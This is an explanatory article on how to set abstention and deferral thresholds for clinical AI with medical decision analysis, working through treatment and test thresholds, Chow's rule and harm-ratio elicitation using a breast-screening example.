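# Setting abstention thresholds for clinical AI with medical decision analysis

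## What it means for a clinical AI to abstain

Clinical AI systems estimate how likely a patient is to have a disease, and some also act on the estimate. An AI abstains when it gives no decision or advice on a case. If the case then passes to a clinician, the abstention is called a deferral and the clinician is called the reviewer. Someone has to choose how sure the system must be before it acts without a reviewer. Medical decision analysis has had a method for setting such cut-offs since 1975. The field compares medical choices by weighing how likely each outcome is and how good or bad it would be.

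Suppose a model gives a woman's screening mammogram a 2% chance of cancer. The system could clear her until her next routine screen, recall her for more tests, or pass the image to a radiologist. If the system clears a hundred women like her, two go home with cancer, and if it recalls them all, 98 have unnecessary tests. Passing the images to a radiologist takes time that other patients need, and radiologists make mistakes too. The right choice depends on how these harms compare, which can't be determined from the 2%. The worked example here assumes, for illustration, that one missed cancer is 20 times as bad as one unneeded recall.

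Health services are getting closer to having to answer such questions. In November 2026, England launched a trial of AI-aided breast screening that should include nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

### Deciding alone and giving advice

Much clinical software never abstains. In interviews for *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, a radiologist complained that the software always provides an answer, and other physicians noted that it does so even when they would remain uncertain.

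Systems that abstain come in two designs. In one, the AI decides some cases by itself. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention* (Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal, 2026) uses such a rule, with three possible outputs: an automated negative, an automated positive, or deferral to a human expert. No clinician looks at the automated cases, so errors in them reach the patient uncorrected.

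In the other design, the AI only advises. A clinician sees every patient and makes every decision, and abstention means that the AI sometimes gives no advice. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) describe such a system as advising selectively rather than always in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*.

Withholding an AI's advice can still affect what a clinician decides, although simulations of AI systems that abstain typically assume that the clinician decides as if there were no AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this assumption with 259 clinicians, who chose treatments for written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, or any combination of these. On the conditions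 that the AI tended to get wrong, clinicians chose correctly 62% of the time when working alone and 50% of the time when they saw the AI's wrong predictions. When the system hid those predictions and displayed a message that it was deferring, accuracy partly recovered, but the clinicians left significantly more patients without treatment they needed than they had with no AI. The experimenters picked which predictions to hide by looking at the true diagnoses. A real system has to guess where it is wrong, and would probably do worse.

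How people react to withheld advice may also depend on whether they consider themselves experts. Wolczynski and colleagues had people make personal finance decisions with an AI that withheld advice at random. Self-described experts became more willing to take the advice they did get, while the others tended to become less willing. Doctors would probably react in similar ways, though this is a guess.

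For an AI that only advises, the value of abstaining depends on how clinicians behave when they know it has abstained, and that behaviour has to be measured. An AI that decides alone, such as the mammogram system, is easier to analyse because the comparison is between an automated decision and a reviewed one. Decision analysis applies most directly to this type of AI.

Abstention does not always bring in a human. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) contrasts research on deferral, which usually models the human expert's performance explicitly, with systems where abstaining often means falling back on an automated default. If an AI abstains on a mammogram and nobody else is assigned to read it, the AI has abstained without deferring, and the result for the woman is much the same as being cleared.

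### Describing what a model gets right

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom a test flags. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom the test does not flag. Neither gives the chance that a flagged person has the disease, because that also depends on prevalence, the share of people tested who have it.

In screening, prevalence is low. In *What Is the Optimal Threshold at Which to Recommend Breast Biopsy?*, Burnside, Chhatwal and Alagoz (2012) used 48,744 screening and diagnostic mammograms that led to 477 cancer diagnoses, or about 1%. Among 10,000 women at that prevalence, a model with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity would flag 90 of the 100 with cancer and 990 of the 9,900 without, so only about 8% of the flagged women would have cancer. In a clinic where 20% of patients have the disease, the same sensitivity and specificity would raise that figure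 to 69%. Overall accuracy is even less informative in screening, since a program that cleared every woman would be right 99% of the time.

*Decision-Making under Miscalibration* (Rothblum and Yona, 2022) defines a model as calibrated if, among the people who receive each prediction, the outcome occurs in exactly the predicted fraction. For example, 2% of the women given a 2% probability of cancer have it. A calibrated model can still be useless. If 1% of all the women have cancer, a model that gave every woman 1% would be calibrated but wouldn't help with any decision. But calibration is necessary for a cut-off on the predicted probability to correspond to the same level of actual risk.

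In expected utility theory, as *Rational decision making in medicine* sets it out, the rational choice is the one with the highest expected utility. A utility is a number for how good an outcome is, often in quality-adjusted life years, which are years of life adjusted downward for poor health. The expected utility of a choice is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability.

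### The 1975 treatment threshold

Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer applied decision analysis to the choice between treating and not treating a patient who may or may not have a disease. This choice has four possible outcomes, each with its own utility.

| | Patient has the disease | Patient does not have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Treat | U1 | U2 |
| Do not treat | U3 | U4 |

Let p be the probability of disease. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, write out the two expected utilities:

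Treat: p × U1 + (1 − p) × U2

Do not treat: p × U3 + (1 − p) × U4

Treating is better when the first line is larger than the second. Move the terms for patients with the disease to one side and the terms for patients without it to the other, and the condition becomes:

p × (U1 − U3) > (1 − p) × (U4 − U2)

The bracket on the left is B, the benefit of treating someone who has the disease. The bracket on the right is H, the harm of treating someone who does not. So treating is better when p × B > (1 − p) × H. The two choices are equally good when

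p = H / (B + H)

and this probability is the treatment threshold. Above it, treat; below it, don't.

"Treat" can stand for other actions. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?*, a study in rural Burkina Faso, uses the broader term "decision threshold" because the same reasoning applies to other choices, such as referring a patient to a higher level of care. In the mammogram example, the action is recall. With B = 20 and H = 1, the threshold is 1/21, or 4.8%. Among 21 women who each have exactly that chance of cancer, we would expect one to have it, so recalling them all gains 20 units for her and loses one unit for each of the other 20.

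The woman at 2% is below the threshold, so the system should clear her if the only choices are to clear or to recall. Recalling a hundred women like her would prevent 2 × 20 = 40 units of harm but cause 98. Clearing them all still leaves 40 units of harm from the two missed cancers. A radiologist who could find both cancers without recalling anyone needlessly would be worth using if the burden of the review was below 40 units per hundred images. The 1975 formula leaves out this option because it assumes that no further diagnostic information is available. Pauker and Kassirer's follow-up, *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), added testing as a third choice and derived two thresholds instead of one. When the "test" is a human reviewer, the range between two such thresholds becomes the abstention zone.

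The treatment threshold depends only on the ratio of B to H, called the harm ratio. Prevalence doesn't appear in the formula because p already accounts for it. Sensitivity and specificity don't appear because they depend on where the cut-off is set. With a lower cut-off, the system catches more cancers and recalls more healthy women. The same result appears in machine learning, where Singh and colleagues give the best cut-off as the cost of a false positive divided by the summed costs of a false positive and a false negative, which is H/(B+H).

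B is easy to get wrong because it is the difference between two outcomes, not how bad the disease is. Rothblum and Yona repeat values for colorectal cancer from earlier work by Gail and Pfeiffer: −100 for a missed cancer, −11 for a cancer found early, −1 for a needless intervention and 0 for a healthy person left alone. Here B is 89, not 100, and the threshold is 1/90, or 1.1%. If finding the cancer early improved the outcome only from −100 to −90, B would be 10 and the threshold would rise to 9.1%, even though a missed cancer would be just as bad. When medicine can do little about a disease, a small chance that the patient has it is a weak reason to act.

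The formula also assumes that the utilities stay the same whatever p is. Djulbegovic and colleagues show that this assumption fails when a model predicts an event that the treatment is supposed to prevent, such as a second blood clot in someone who has already had one. Using the event both as the "disease" and as the harm counts it twice. In that case, they argue, the doctor should treat when the untreated risk of the event exceeds the harm of treatment divided by the proportion of events that treatment prevents. If a drug causes serious bleeding in 2% of patients and prevents 80% of clots, and a bleed is as bad as a clot, the cut-off is a 2.5% risk of clotting. The original formula works for the mammogram because a pathologist can confirm cancer under a microscope.

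### What "95% confident" implies

Developers may prefer a simpler rule that sounds careful, like "act when 95% confident." This rule still implies an awkward judgement about how many needless recalls are as bad as a missed cancer, even though it seems to avoid one.

The threshold formula can also be used in reverse to find the harm ratio that would justify a given cut-off p, which is (1 − p)/p. Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues (2024), in *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making*, recommend this form to clinicians because it does not require them to put a number on every outcome first. Acting at a 20% chance of disease makes sense only if failing to act is at least 4 times as harmful as acting needlessly. At 6%, it must be about 16 times as harmful.

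With a threshold of 95%, the ratio of the harm of a missed cancer to that of a needless recall is 0.05/0.95, or 1/19. Anyone who recalls women only at a 95% chance of cancer, and clears the rest, is treating one needless recall as 19 times worse than one missed cancer. In the worked example, a missed cancer is 20 times worse than a needless recall, so the two judgements differ by a factor of 380.

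The rule can reasonably be read as deferring a woman with a 90% chance of cancer rather than clearing her. The system would then clear women when it is 95% sure they are healthy, recall them when it is 95% sure they have cancer, and send everyone else to a reviewer. This is much more sensible, but using the same confidence threshold for both decisions makes sense only if the two errors are equally bad. Clearing a hundred women who each have a 5% chance of cancer would miss five cancers on average, causing 100 units of harm. Recalling a hundred women who each have a 95% chance would lead to five needless recalls on average, causing 5 units of harm. Either decision saves the reviewer a hundred images. If that saving justifies only about 5 units of harm, then 100 is far too much. If it justifies 100, the system could recall many more women without review.

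Accuracy targets have the same flaw because accuracy weights all errors equally, which implies a harm ratio of 1 and a treatment threshold of 50%. *Deep learning-based genetic disease prediction with Monte Carlo (MC) dropout uncertainty estimation* reports that a model's accuracy rose from 93.3% to at least 95% when it kept only the 70% of predictions it was most confident in. This is an improvement, but accuracy alone does not show whether the remaining errors are missed diseases or false alarms.

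In *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains*, a model for images of the digestive tract kept its most confident 25% of cases and deferred the rest. When image resolution differed from that of the training data, accuracy on the kept cases was 85%, up from 68% with no deferral. Specificity on the kept cases was 98.5%, but sensitivity was only 61%, so the model still missed nearly four in ten of the abnormal cases it kept. Its confidence was mostly useful for recognising normal images, which a hospital that looked only at accuracy could easily fail to notice.

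A round figure can be a reasonable threshold. Breast radiologists have long recommended a biopsy when the chance of cancer exceeds 2%, which implies a harm ratio of 49. Burnside and colleagues trace the figure to studies showing that certain findings on a mammogram carried a risk below 2%, low enough to justify an early follow-up scan instead. BI-RADS, the standard reporting system for breast imaging, adopted the figure, and radiologists came to apply it to lesions of all kinds. The radiologist Stamatia Destounis told Diagnostic Imaging (2026), in an interview about the system's latest version, that it is still the criterion. Nobody had derived the threshold from the harms until Burnside and colleagues did so with a model that maximised quality-adjusted life years. They got 2% for women aged 42 to 75, 1% for younger women and 3% to 5% for older ones. The traditional figure was, partly by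 luck, about right for most patients.

It also casts some doubt on the harm ratio of 20 in the worked example. A recall for more imaging is milder than a biopsy, so we would expect its threshold to be below 2%, not above it. A real screening programme might well need a harm ratio far above 20.

### The order of work

The calculation comes first because it is quick and shows which numbers matter. Even with invented values, a hospital can see that doubling the harm ratio from 20 to 40 lowers the treatment threshold from 4.8% to 2.4%. It then has to measure the harms so that the ratio is based on more than a guess. Next, it has to estimate the deferral cost, which is the time, money and delay that review adds, expressed in the same units as B and H.

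At that point the hospital has thresholds but no reason to trust the probabilities it will compare with them. If 8% of the women to whom the model gives a 4% probability of cancer actually have it, the hospital will clear women it should recall, even with a correct threshold of 4.8%. It therefore has to check calibration before applying the thresholds. Next, it tests the thresholds on patients whose outcomes are known and scores the results by net benefit, which credits true positives and subtracts false positives weighted by their relative harm. Adapting the thresholds to patients for whom the harms differ, as they did with age in the biopsy model, is worthwhile only after this test. The last step is to audit the thresholds for as long as the system is in use, because both the patients and the model are likely to change.

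## Calculating the two thresholds

*The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, by Pauker and Kassirer, defines two thresholds for the probability of disease. They apply when a doctor can run a diagnostic test before deciding whether to treat, and the test is sometimes wrong and may do harm. Below the "testing" threshold, the doctor should neither test nor treat. Above the "test-treatment" threshold, the doctor should treat without testing. The doctor should run the test and follow its result only when the probability is between the two.

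A test is worth running only if its result could change the decision, and de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues use this principle to explain both thresholds in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (2023). The testing threshold is the probability of disease that a positive result would raise exactly to the treatment threshold. Below it, even a positive result leaves the disease too unlikely to treat. The test-treatment threshold is the probability that a negative result would lower exactly to the treatment threshold. Above it, a negative result is not enough to justify withholding treatment. These calculations are exact for a test that is free and harmless, and any cost or risk narrows the range of probabilities in which testing is worthwhile.

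The range can move a long way when the harms change. For a stable hospital patient with HIV who may have tuberculosis, de Rooij and colleagues report a treatment threshold of 79.6%, with a rapid genetic test worth doing at probabilities of tuberculosis between 8.2% and 97%. For an unstable patient, the treatment threshold is 3.4% and the same test is worth doing between 0.08% and 23%. The implied harm ratio rises from about a quarter to about 28. Researchers inferred these treatment thresholds from South African clinicians' decisions about hypothetical patients, so the thresholds describe how clinicians decide, which may not be how they should.

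### A clinician as the test

To apply the model to deferral, treat the reviewer as the test. The reviewer has a sensitivity, Se, and a specificity, Sp, and each review has a deferral cost, c. The algebra is easier with costs than with utilities, and Kohn (2009), in *Derivation of No Treat-Test and Test-Treat Probability Thresholds*, sets it out that way for medical students. Count everything relative to making the right decision for free. For a patient with probability of disease p, the expected costs are:

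Rule out: p × B

Act: (1 − p) × H

Defer: c + p × (1 − Se) × B + (1 − p) × (1 − Sp) × H

Ruling out the disease incurs a loss of B if the patient has it, and acting incurs a loss of H if the patient does not. Deferring always incurs a loss of c, plus the losses from the reviewer's errors. The reviewer misses the disease in a fraction 1 − Se of the patients who have it and acts needlessly on a fraction 1 − Sp of those who don't.

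Deferring is better than ruling out when the third line is smaller than the first. Subtract p × (1 − Se) × B from both sides and the condition becomes:

c + (1 − p) × (1 − Sp) × H < p × Se × B

On the left are the cost of the review and the needless actions it leads to. On the right is the harm it prevents by finding disease. Solving for p gives the point where the two sides are equal:

lower threshold = [c + (1 − Sp) × H] / [Se × B + (1 − Sp) × H]

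The comparison with acting works the same way, except that the review now helps by preventing needless actions and does harm when the reviewer wrongly dismisses a real case. Deferring is better than acting when:

c + p × (1 − Se) × B < (1 − p) × Sp × H

and so:

upper threshold = [Sp × H − c] / [Sp × H + (1 − Se) × B]

Böttcher and Felder (2025) give the same two formulas for medical tests in *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests*, with the sum of the test's price and its harm to the patient in place of c.

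### The mammogram with a reviewer

In the worked example, B is 20 and H is 1, so one unit is the harm of one unneeded recall. Suppose c is 0.05, so 20 reviews are as bad as one unneeded recall.

With a perfect radiologist, the lower threshold is 0.05/20, or 0.25%. At that probability, one woman in 400 has cancer, and 400 reviews count as 20 units of harm, the same as missing her cancer. The upper threshold is 0.95/1, or 95%. Of 20 women at that probability, one has no cancer, so recalling all 20 does one unit of harm, the same as reviewing them all.

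If the radiologist has a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 97%, the lower threshold becomes 0.08/17.43, or 0.46%, and the upper threshold becomes 0.92/3.57, or 26%. The woman with a 2% chance of cancer, whom the treatment threshold alone would have cleared, now falls in the abstention zone. Clearing a hundred women like her has an expected loss of 40 units. Having the radiologist review them has an expected loss of about 13 units: 5 for the radiologist's time, 5.2 for missed cancers and 2.9 for needless recalls.

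| Sensitivity | Specificity | c | Lower threshold | Upper threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0.05 | 0.25% | 95% |
| 87% | 97% | 0 | 0.17% | 27% |
| 87% | 97% | 0.05 | 0.46% | 26% |
| 87% | 97% | 0.40 | 2.5% | 16% |
| 87% | 97% | 0.80 | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| 95% | 97% | 0.05 | 0.42% | 47% |

Allowing for the radiologist's errors lowers the threshold at which the system recalls a woman on its own from 95% to 26%, because those errors are mostly missed cancers, each of which counts as 20 units of harm. Suppose 100 women each have a 50% chance of cancer. Recalling them all does 50 units of harm on average. If they go to the radiologist instead, an average of 6.5 of the 50 expected cancers are missed, which does 130 units of harm, excluding the radiologist's time.

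If a woman's chance of cancer starts at 50%, for example, and the radiologist sees nothing wrong, her chance is still about 12%, well above the treatment threshold of 4.8%. She should be recalled whatever the radiologist sees, so asking the radiologist would not change the decision. An all-clear from this radiologist brings a woman under the treatment threshold only if her chance starts below about 27%.

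Making review cheaper therefore barely changes the upper threshold, which would rise only from 26% to 27% if review were free. The radiologist's sensitivity matters much more. A radiologist who found 95% of cancers would raise the threshold to 47%, and one who found 99% would raise it to 79%.

A screening programme might still be uneasy about recalling women without review when three in four of them are healthy, even though the recall is only for more tests. If the action were surgery, H would be much larger relative to B, and the upper threshold would rise. The upper threshold also concerns few women, so most of the radiologist's workload depends on the lower one. If 1% of those screened have cancer and the model is calibrated, its predictions average 1%, so fewer than 4% of women can have a prediction of 26% or more.

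### When no case is worth deferring

As c rises, the two thresholds move towards each other until the abstention zone disappears. Böttcher and Felder show that a test is most valuable exactly at the treatment threshold, so a review that isn't worthwhile there isn't worthwhile at any other probability.

At the treatment threshold, ruling out and acting are equally bad, and each has an expected cost of BH/(B + H). In the example this is 20/21, or 0.95. A reviewer reduces that cost by a fraction Se + Sp − 1, which statisticians call the Youden index. It is 1 for a perfect reviewer and 0 for one who tosses a coin. Deferral is therefore never worthwhile when:

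c ≥ (Se + Sp − 1) × BH/(B + H)

With a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 97%, the right-hand side is 0.84 × 0.95, or 0.80. The assumed cost of 0.05 is far below that. Even if the true cost were eight times as high, the radiologist should still see every woman whose risk is between 2.5% and 16%.

BH/(B + H) is always smaller than H, so a review that is as burdensome as one unneeded action is never worthwhile, however bad it is to miss the disease, because the system could just act. This could easily matter when the action is a cheap blood test and the reviewer is a specialist with a long waiting list.

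### Chow's rule and the single confidence cut-off

In 1970 C. K. Chow, working on pattern recognition, reached a similar rule for classifiers that may refuse to classify an item. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) describes the set-up as assigning a loss of 0 to a correct answer, 1 to a wrong one and c to a rejection. The best rule is to reject whenever the most probable class has a probability of 1 − c or less. With two classes, this means rejecting when p lies between c and 1 − c (*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, 2020).

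If B and H are both 1 and the reviewer is perfect, the two thresholds are c and 1 − c. This is Chow's rule, which is therefore a special case of the 1980 model. "Act when 95% confident, otherwise defer" is Chow's rule with a rejection cost of 0.05. The rule also covers an imperfect reviewer if the reviewer's sensitivity and specificity are equal. If the reviewer is wrong about a fraction e of patients with the disease and the same fraction of those without it, and B and H are still 1, the expected loss from each deferral is c + e, and the thresholds are c + e and 1 − c − e.

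In 2013 the European Society of Cardiology also used this special case, apparently without meaning to, when it advised testing for stable coronary artery disease only if its probability was between 15% and 85%. It reasoned that the non-invasive tests were right about 85% of the time, so outside that range doctors would make fewer mistakes without them. Böttcher and Felder point out that this ignores the cost of testing and implicitly assumes that the two errors are equally bad. They use a harm ratio of 1.9 for this disease in their own calculations. With that ratio and a free test of the same accuracy, the formulas give a range of 8.5% to 75%.

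Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, prove that a single confidence cut-off cannot suit two errors that differ in harm. Their system predicts whether the Columbia River is too warm for salmon on a given day. They assume a loss of 100 for a missed warm day, 3 for a false alarm and 1 for an expert review. If the reviewer is always right, the system should defer a prediction of "safe" when its chance of being wrong exceeds 1/100, and a prediction of "too warm" when that chance exceeds 1/3. They describe the comparison behind this result as standard.

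For the mammogram, the corresponding limits on the chance of error are 0.25% for clearing a woman and 5% for recalling her. A single confidence cut-off can match only one of these limits. At 95%, the system clears women whose chance of cancer is as high as 5%, which is 20 times the limit. At 99.75%, clearing is safe enough, but radiologists also have to read the images of women whose chance of cancer is between 95% and 99.75%, whom it would be better to recall directly.

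With an imperfect reviewer, relying on confidence can even lead to the wrong automatic decision. Under the assumed costs, the best choice for a woman with a 30% chance of cancer is to recall her at once. Most software would describe her as "70% likely to be healthy", so a confidence rule would either clear her or defer her. The rule that Yu and colleagues use would also fail, because it fixes the automatic decision by whether p is above 50% and then compares only that decision with review. It would choose review over clearing her and never consider recall. A system needs to compare clearing, review and recall.

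This may explain an odd result in the simulations: a fully automatic system with a cut-off set by the costs did better than the system with a reviewer who was right only 70% of the time. The automatic system cost 0.596 per day, while the system with the reviewer cost 1.563 if it allowed for the reviewer's errors and 1.994 if it assumed a perfect reviewer.

The asymmetric rule didn't perform best in Yu and colleagues' main test either. With a perfect reviewer, its average loss was 0.567 per day when it relied on a separately trained estimate of the chance of error, compared with 0.416 for plain Chow's rule. Yu and colleagues note that their system had to recognise error risks of around 1% after training on only 1,195 days of data. A breast screening programme would need accurate probability estimates near 0.46%.

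Chow's rule also depends on accurate probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. Two separate thresholds may therefore be justified even when false positives and false negatives are equally harmful.

### Does the reviewer do equally well on every case?

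The formulas use the same sensitivity and specificity for all patients, whatever the AI's score. This assumption is doubtful because a radiologist and an AI work from the same image, and a faint tumour is hard for both to detect. Böttcher and Felder make a similar assumption when they combine several tests, and concede that in practice the results may be correlated.

Suppose the radiologist finds 60% of the cancers that the AI scores very low and 95% of those it scores high. If we use the first figure to calculate the lower threshold and the second to calculate the upper, the abstention zone runs from 0.67% to 47%, compared with 0.46% to 26% before. Both thresholds rise because review is now less useful for women with low scores and more useful for women with high scores. Using only the radiologist's average sensitivity would make both thresholds wrong.

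The thresholds may also change how well the reviewer performs, since they determine which cases the reviewer sees. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) tested three deferral methods for detecting a collapsed lung on chest X-rays. When set to defer about 10% of all cases, the methods deferred 38% to 48% of those in the rarer class. The researchers then had 226 people sort 150 images of galaxies into smooth and not smooth. People who saw a very unbalanced mix were less accurate on the more common type than people who saw a balanced mix, whichever type was common. The researchers suspect that a long run of the same answer made participants doubt their own judgement.

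Results from volunteers looking at galaxies may not apply to radiologists reading mammograms. Earlier research on visual search, which Pesenti and colleagues also discuss, found that people miss more targets when targets are rare, including in real mammography. If both effects occur in a set of deferred mammograms where cancer is uncommon, the effect seen in the galaxy volunteers would lower specificity and the missed targets would lower sensitivity. Se and Sp measured in ordinary screening may therefore not hold for the deferred cases. A hospital may have to set provisional thresholds, measure how its reviewers perform on the cases those thresholds defer, and recalculate.

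### Review is rarely a plain yes or no

Radiologists have degrees of suspicion, but the formulas reduce each review to "recall" or "clear" at a fixed cutoff. Mungan's *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* shows that this simplification makes testing look less useful than it is. When a test gives a graded result, the best cutoff between positive and negative depends on how likely the disease was before the test. Fixing the cutoff in advance makes the testing threshold too high, the test-treatment threshold too low, or both, which leads to too little testing.

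For deferral, this means that the true abstention zone is probably wider than the formulas suggest. When a woman already has a 40% chance of cancer, the radiologist should recall her on the slightest suspicion. If reading this leniently gives a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 80%, the upper threshold is 54%. When a woman has a very low chance of cancer, the radiologist should recall her only on strong suspicion. If reading this strictly gives a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 99.5%, the lower threshold is 0.37%. The same radiologist is now worth consulting between 0.37% and 54%, compared with 0.46% to 26% with fixed sensitivity and specificity. These accuracies are invented, but the widening follows from Mungan's result.

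Getting this benefit requires taking the AI's probability into account when deciding what counts as suspicious. Showing the probability to the radiologist is risky, because clinicians in the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues did worse when they saw wrong predictions. It would also make the radiologist's errors depend more on the AI's errors. It might be safer for the radiologist to record a level of suspicion without seeing the AI's probability, and for software to combine the two.

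Combining human and machine input can produce higher accuracy than handing each case to one or the other. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) gives a constructed example in which the human and the machine each rely on a different feature of a case, and each is right only half the time. However the system divides the cases between them, its accuracy stays at one half. A predictor that uses both features does better. Real radiologists and AI systems overlap far more in the information they use, so the gain would be smaller.

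### Do the costs simply add up?

The formulas add the same c for every review, separately from any errors, but waiting for a review matters much more to a woman with cancer than to one without. Suppose that the delay does one unit of extra harm to a woman with cancer, a twentieth of the harm of a missed cancer, and no extra harm to a healthy woman. Adding this unit to (1 − Se) × B in the formula for the upper threshold lowers the threshold from 26% to 20%, so slow review is another reason to recall high-risk women directly. The lower threshold rises only from 0.46% to 0.49%.

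Costs also aren't additive when reviewers are short of time, because the hundredth case of the day may wait longer than the first or get a more hurried look. Yu and colleagues prove that if the radiologist can read only a fixed number of images, the best policy is to defer the cases with the largest expected saving, stopping early if further reviews would cost more than they save. In the example, the saving is about 0.75 units for a woman at the treatment threshold of 4.8%, 0.38 at 15% and 0.27 at 2%, so the radiologist should start with the women close to 4.8%. Ranking cases by uncertainty in the usual sense would put the women nearest 50% first, although this radiologist shouldn't read their images at all.

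### When the probability itself is in doubt

These calculations treat p as known. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event*, study what can go wrong when a decision-maker treats an estimated probability as exact. The usual threshold is optimal if the model has the right form and there is enough data. They show that if the form is wrong, more data may not fix the estimates, and that threshold may no longer be the best one.

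They judge each combination of model and threshold by its maximum regret. Regret is how much worse a decision does than the best decision that could have been made knowing the true probability. Minimax regret means choosing the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. This method requires a range of possible probabilities, but no assumption about which are more likely.

Horowitz and Lee (2026), in *Binary Classification with the Maximum Score Model and Linear Programming*, apply minimax regret to abstention. Their method sometimes leaves it unclear which of two classes is right for a case. They show that abstaining is then the minimax-regret choice if its worst-case regret is no larger than that of either possible mistake. Otherwise, the decision-maker should pick the class with the smaller worst-case regret, even though the right one is still unclear.

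In the mammogram example, minimizing worst-case regret can favor deferring women or recalling them, depending on the range of probabilities. Suppose a hospital knows only that a woman's chance of cancer is between 0.1% and 2%. If it clears a hundred such women, the worst case is that they were all at 2%, and it has done 27 units more harm than it would have by deferring them. If it defers them, the worst case is that they were all at 0.1%, and it has lost about 6 units compared with clearing them. The hospital should defer because its worst-case regret is smaller. If the range is instead 5% to 60%, recalling a hundred women has a worst-case regret of 74 units, while deferring them has one of 122, because the radiologist would miss so many cancers if they were all at 60%. The hospital should therefore recall these women, even though their probabilities are far more uncertain.

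A well-known weakness of minimax regret is that extreme possibilities determine its recommendation. If the hospital knew nothing about the women's chances of cancer, the rule would recommend recalling all of them, in case they all have cancer and the radiologist misses 13%. Knowing only that 1% of women screened have cancer reverses this recommendation, because recalling everyone would then result in a loss of 0.99 units per woman, compared with 0.11 if the radiologist read every image.

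## Putting numbers on the harm of errors

The harm ratio of 20 in the mammogram example is made up, so every threshold calculated from it depends on a guess. A hospital that wants a better number can ask people what trade-off they would accept, calculate the ratio from health outcomes, or infer it from guidelines or from what doctors already do. The resulting ratios differ, sometimes by a factor of several hundred, partly because each method has its own bias.

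Every method needs a clear description of the two errors. A cancer the system misses might be found within months, when the woman notices a lump, or years later at her next screen. An unneeded recall might mean a second mammogram or a needle biopsy. People who picture different errors will give different ratios even if they share the same values.

### How many biopsies to find one cancer?

The quickest method is to ask a clinician for the largest number of procedures worth doing to find one case. Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg (2016), in *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models*, give the example of prostate biopsy. A urologist who would do at most 10 biopsies to find one high-grade cancer accepts up to nine unneeded biopsies for each cancer found, so the harm ratio is 9 and the treatment threshold is 10%. An answer of n gives a ratio of n − 1 and a threshold of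 1/n, so the ratio of 20 in the mammogram example means recalling up to 21 women to find one cancer.

Vickers and colleagues also report a urologist's reasons for considering thresholds between 5% and 20%. The urologist argues that nobody should have a biopsy at a risk below 5%, because about 5% of 70-year-olds have high-grade disease and doctors don't biopsy nearly everyone that age. This argument assumes that current practice is correct, so it can't be used to find out whether that practice is wrong. The urologist adds that biopsy causes infection in about 4% of men, and that the risk of cancer should be higher than the risk of infection. Comparing the two risks this way makes sense only if an infection is about as bad as a late diagnosis.

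Clinicians may also give the average risk of the patients they act on, when the threshold is the risk of the borderline patient. If a screening programme recalls 10 women for each cancer it finds, the average recalled woman has a 10% chance of cancer, but the recalled woman with the least suspicious image might have a 2% chance. It is safer to describe a group of patients who all have the same risk and ask whether to act on all of them or none.

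### Rating regret

In *How do physicians decide to treat*, Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues (2014) had physicians use two sliding scales to rate their regret at failing to treat a patient who would have benefited and their regret at harming a patient with unnecessary treatment. Dividing the first rating by the second gives the harm ratio. Ratings of 80 and 20, for example, give a ratio of 4 and a threshold of 20%.

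A scale from 0 to 100 works well for a ratio of 4 but badly for a ratio of 500. Someone who rates a missed cancer at 100 would have to rate a needless recall at 0.2, and few people will place a slider that precisely. The method will therefore probably give ratios that are too low in screening. The slider's starting position may also influence answers, and the researchers randomised it between 0% and 100%.

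### Choosing between hypothetical tests

In a discrete choice experiment, people choose repeatedly between hypothetical options, and researchers infer from their choices how much each feature matters. Boone, Mallett and colleagues (2013), in *Patients' & Healthcare Professionals' Values Regarding True- & False-Positive Diagnosis*, asked 75 patients and 50 healthcare professionals to choose between two versions of CT colonography, a scan of the bowel for cancer and polyps. The "enhanced" version found 95% of cancers instead of 85%. At a cancer prevalence of 0.2%, that meant one extra cancer found per 5,000 people screened. In return, its specificity fell in steps from 95% to as low as 10%, and each false positive led to an unneeded colonoscopy.

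The median patient accepted 4,250 extra false positives to detect the one extra cancer, and the median professional accepted 1,250. For polyps, the figures were 22 and 6. The cancer ratios imply thresholds of 0.02% and 0.08%, both below the 0.2% risk of the average person in the experiment. If these answers are taken literally, both groups should want everyone to skip the scan and have a colonoscopy. The researchers had told the patients that colonoscopy perforates the bowel in 1 in 500 people. At that rate, 4,250 needless colonoscopies would cause eight or nine perforations.

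People are unlikely to hold exactly these values. The experiment also offered no number above 4,250, and 27 of the 72 patients analysed still refused to trade after seeing extra slides about the harms, so it could not set an upper limit on their harm ratio.

The choice of prevalence matters even more. Someone who would give up 45 percentage points of specificity for 10 points of sensitivity has a harm ratio of about 2,250 if 0.2% of people have cancer, but only about 450 if 1% do. If people think in percentages instead of numbers of people, their harm ratio will depend on the prevalence they are given. This may explain much of the gap between the harm ratios for cancer and for polyps, since the experiment assumed that 25% of people had polyps. For patients and professionals combined, the acceptable fall in specificity was only three times as large for cancer as for polyps (45 points against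 15), yet the resulting harm ratios were 2,250 and 6.

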